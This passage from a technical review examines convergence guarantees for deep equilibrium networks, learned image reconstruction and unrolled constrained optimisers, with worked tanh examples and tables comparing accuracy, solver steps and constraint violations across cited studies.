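so a slightly smaller λ would also work, which is a contradiction. Hence u ≤ v, and by the same argument v ≤ u.

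In the tanh example with w = 2 and x = 0.1, the only non-negative solution is about 0.97, although the slope of f at z = 0 is nearly 2. The solver never reaches the two negative solutions from a non-negative start. With x = 0, the condition g(0) > 0 fails, and both 0 and 0.96 are solutions. To avoid this, the tanh version of the model passes its input through a function that makes every entry positive.

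The conditions hold for all non-negative weights, and training keeps the weights non-negative by setting any negative ones to zero after each update. Repeated application then converges geometrically, but the theorem does not give the rate. With w = 1 and x = 0.001, for example, each step near the solution removes only about 2% of the error.

The table gives the best test accuracy of each kind of model, in per cent, with the number of weights in brackets. The monotone operator results come from Winston and Kolter's paper.

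| Dataset | Monotone operator | Positive concave |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1 (84,000) | 99.3 (41,000) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.4 (170,000) | 93.0 (131,000) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 74.0 (172,000) | 78.2 (131,000) |
| CIFAR-10, augmented data | 89.0 (1 million) | 89.2 (661,000) |

The positive concave models did at least as well with fewer weights, though Gabor and colleagues also tried more configurations of them. In a model with one convolutional layer and sigmoid activations, the solver needed fewer than eight iterations, and the number did not grow during training. The comparison did not include an unconstrained deep equilibrium model, so it does not show how much the constraint limits performance.

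They also found that the largest singular value of W was above 1 for most of training with three of the four activations, and concluded that Banach's theorem would not have established uniqueness in those cases. This does not follow for the sigmoid, because its slope never exceeds ¼ and the layer is therefore a contraction as long as the largest singular value is below 4.

### Lipschitz-controlled multiscale models

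Sato and Iiduka do compare their models with an unconstrained one. They start from the multiscale model that Bai and co-authors introduced in 2020, which processes an image at several resolutions at once, and change each operation that could have a large Lipschitz constant:

1. The normalisation step subtracts the mean but no longer divides by the standard deviation, which can be close to zero.
2. The activation is max(0, az) with a ≤ 1, so its Lipschitz constant is a.
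3. After each update, training projects the weights of every convolution so that their spectral norm stays within a cap.
4. Weighted averages replace the sums that combine a layer's input with its output, or one resolution with another.

Multiplying and adding the constants of the separate operations gives an upper bound L for the whole layer. L depends only on settings the developer chooses, so the developer can calculate it before training. If L is below 1, the layer is a contraction for all weights within the caps.

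Sato and Iiduka tested networks with 10 million weights on CIFAR-10, allowing the solver at most 18 steps. Jacobian regularisation, a method from 2021, adds a penalty, with a fixed coefficient, on the size of the Jacobian J at the solution. Like other penalties, it does not guarantee convergence, so a developer would have to check for convergence after training.

| Model | Accuracy | Solver steps at test time | Time at test time | Training speed-up |
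|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 93.23% | 18.0 | 63.9 ms | 1 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 91.86% | 7.0 (capped at 7) | 39.2 ms | 2.22 |
| L = 14.43 | 93.73% | 15.5 | 54.1 ms | 1.28 |
| L = 1.0 | 91.44% | 4.8 | 22.6 ms | 3.33 |
| L = 0.03 | 90.47% | 2.0 | 13.3 ms | 4.75 |

Only the last model has the guarantee, which requires L to be strictly below 1. It lost 2.8 percentage points of accuracy. The unconstrained model nearly always used all 18 steps, so it probably stopped before reaching the tolerance on most images. Its accuracy was still 93%, so a network can evidently classify well without finding its fixed point.

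With L = 0.03, two steps leave at most 0.09% of the initial error. But feeding the output back in also changes very little, so the guaranteed model is close to an ordinary network that applies its layer once or twice, and it loses most of the benefit of infinite depth. A model with L just below 1 would be a better test of how much the guarantee reduces performance, and the results for L = 1.0 suggest a loss of about 1.8 points.

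L is also a poor predictor of speed. Removing the cap on the convolutions makes the bound meaningless, but it reduced the number of forward steps in training from 5.4 to 3.8 and raised accuracy to 91.94%. Sato and Iiduka acknowledge that their theory did not predict this. Restoring the original normalisation made the solver hit its 18-step limit again.

Another comparison suggests caution about small differences in accuracy. A shortcut called Jacobian-free backpropagation replaces the inverse of I − J with the identity matrix. With L = 0.03 this changes the gradient signal by at most about 3%, yet accuracy fell from 90.47% to 87.26%. An error that small seems unlikely to have caused the drop, so other details of the training runs may affect accuracy as much as the constraint does.

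### Image reconstruction

Convergence theorems are also available for networks that reconstruct images from incomplete measurements. An MRI scan is faster if the scanner takes only a quarter of the usual measurements, but many images then fit the data. Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2021), in *Deep Equilibrium Architectures for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, choose among them with a trained network R. If A is the matrix that turns an image x into measurements y, their simplest method repeats

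x ← x + ηAᵀ(y − Ax) − ηR(x).

The first correction brings the image closer to the measurements, and the second makes it more like the training images.

Let ε be the Lipschitz constant of R(x) − x, and let μ and L now be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of AᵀA. If the step size η is below 1/(L + 1), the whole update has a Lipschitz constant of at most

1 − η(1 + μ − ε).

The map is therefore a contraction if ε < 1 + μ. In MRI with missing measurements, some changes to the image leave the data unaffected, so μ = 0 and the condition becomes ε < 1. With ε = 0.9 and η = 0.4, the contraction constant is 0.96.

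A second method applies R after the data correction, x ← R(x + ηAᵀ(y − Ax)). Its theorem requires μ > 0 and ε < 2μ/(L − μ). For L = 1 and μ = 0.1, ε must be below 0.22. If μ = 0, the data correction leaves some differences between images unchanged, and R can stretch them by a factor of up to 1 + ε, so the proof fails. A third method, based on the ADMM algorithm, also needs μ > 0.

Gilton and colleagues controlled ε with spectral normalisation, which rescales the weights of every layer of the learned network so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. They applied it both when first training the network to remove noise and when training the full method. If the normalised layers compute R(x) − x, this ensures that ε ≤ 1, which is enough for the first theorem when μ > 0. When μ = 0, it ensures only a constant of at most 1, which is too large to guarantee a contraction. For the second theorem,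 ε ≤ 1 is enough only if μ is more than a third of L, which is unlikely for a strong blur that removes nearly all fine detail.

They report no estimate of ε for the trained networks and no run without the normalisation, so the experiments do not show whether the bound on ε was necessary. The second and third methods still appeared to converge when the condition on μ failed, on MRI and on compressed sensing, another problem with too few measurements. The conditions are therefore probably stricter than necessary, but apparent convergence on test images does not guarantee convergence on new ones.

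Unrolling, the rival approach, trains the same update for a fixed number of steps, in this case ten. The equilibrium version produced better images in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the second method on MRI with a quarter of the measurements, its average signal-to-noise ratio was 33.7 decibels, against 32.5 for unrolling, which corresponds to a squared error about a quarter lower. The equilibrium version took 1.17 seconds per image and the unrolled one 0.25. Running an unrolled network for more steps than it was trained for made its images much worse.

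The equilibrium results depended on the solver. The 33.7 decibels came from Anderson acceleration, which combines several earlier iterates to choose the next one. Plain iteration reached only 31.9 decibels. Applied to the same contraction, both methods would converge to the same image. Plain iteration may have stopped too early, because it ended when an iterate changed by less than 0.1%, and with a contraction constant of 0.96 the remaining error can be 24 times the last change. Training may also have produced different networks, because the comparison varied the solver in training as well as in testing.

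### Unrolled optimisers

An unrolled network can also learn to solve constrained problems. In *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization*, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) train two networks that together replace dual ascent. The first takes the multipliers and approximately minimises the Lagrangian in four layers. The second updates the multipliers in 16 layers and calls the first in each layer. Hadou and Ribeiro use the method mainly on convex problems, where a zero duality gap justifies the dual approach.

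This design does not ensure that each layer improves on the one before, so Hadou and Ribeiro add that requirement to training. On average over the training problems, each layer of the first network must at least halve the gradient of the Lagrangian, and each layer of the second must at least halve the constraint violation.

The trained layers satisfy these requirements only approximately. The theory assumes that each one holds up to an error ζ with probability at least 1 − δ. If M is the largest possible violation and β is the factor by which each layer should reduce it, the expected violation after k layers is at most

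(1 − δ)ᵏβᵏ × (initial violation) + (ζ + δM/(1 − δ))/(1 − β).

The first term vanishes quickly as layers are added, but the second stays the same at any depth. It is about 0.022 when β = 0.5, ζ = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and M = 1. A contraction has no such constant term because every step shrinks the error from every starting point.

Hadou and Ribeiro state that the bound also holds only on average over problems like those in training. It assumes that training finds a good enough solution. Training is itself a non-convex constrained problem, which they solve with multipliers.

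The table gives results on 100 new quadratic programs with 1,000 variables and 812 constraints. Violations are percentages of the size of the limits, and the last column is the largest violation in each problem, averaged over the problems. OSQP, a conventional solver, was stopped after the same amount of time.

| Method | Gap in objective | Average violation | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
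| Unrolled, with descent requirements | 4.28% | 0.024% | 1.40% |
| Unrolled, without them | 3.30% | 0.553% | 11.97% |
| OSQP | 0.39% | 0.059% | 2.49% |

The descent requirements cut the average violation by a factor of 23 but made the objective slightly worse. They are less effective at finding the optimum, because multipliers that are too large also remove violations. The measured errors fit this explanation, since most of the remaining error in complementary slackness came from constraints that the solution strictly satisfied, where the multipliers should be zero.

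The networks' main advantage is speed on large problems. On problems with 10,000 variables, ten times as many as in training, they took 0.5 seconds, while OSQP took 8.1 seconds to reach the same accuracy.

### Convergence and compliance

A network can converge reliably to an output that breaks a limit. With w = 0.5 and x = 1, the tanh network is a contraction and its only solution is about 0.895. If the output must not exceed 0.5, the network converges to a value 0.395 above the limit from every starting value. Starting from z = 0, which is permitted, the first step gives 0.76 and the second 0.88. Solving more accurately brings the output closer to 0.895, so it does not correct the violation.

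The same distinction applies to reconstructed images. At a fixed point of the first method, Aᵀ(y − Ax) = R(x). Unless R(x) is zero, the image does not fit the measurements as closely as possible. Where the scanner has measured nothing, the data correction has no effect and R alone determines the image. The iteration can therefore converge to an image that shows convincing detail not present in the patient.

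Contraction limits how much the output can change. If f has Lipschitz constants K in z and M in x, the solution changes by at most M/(1 − K) times the change in the input. For the tanh network with w = 0.5, this factor is 2. Like the Lipschitz bounds for ordinary networks, this bound does not show whether the output is acceptable.

Convergence guarantees that the output satisfies a constraint only if the developer builds that constraint into the map. In Πnet, for example, the iteration consists of projections whose fixed points correspond to feasible outputs. For the tanh network, the developer can cap the output at 0.5 by changing the map to min(0.5, tanh(0.5z + x)). This map is still a contraction with constant 0.5, because taking the minimum never increases distances, and its fixed point for x = 1 is 0.5.

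A contracting layer also does not make the training update a contraction. If w is the product of two weights, as in the two-weight network from the first section, training can still reach different weights from different starting points.
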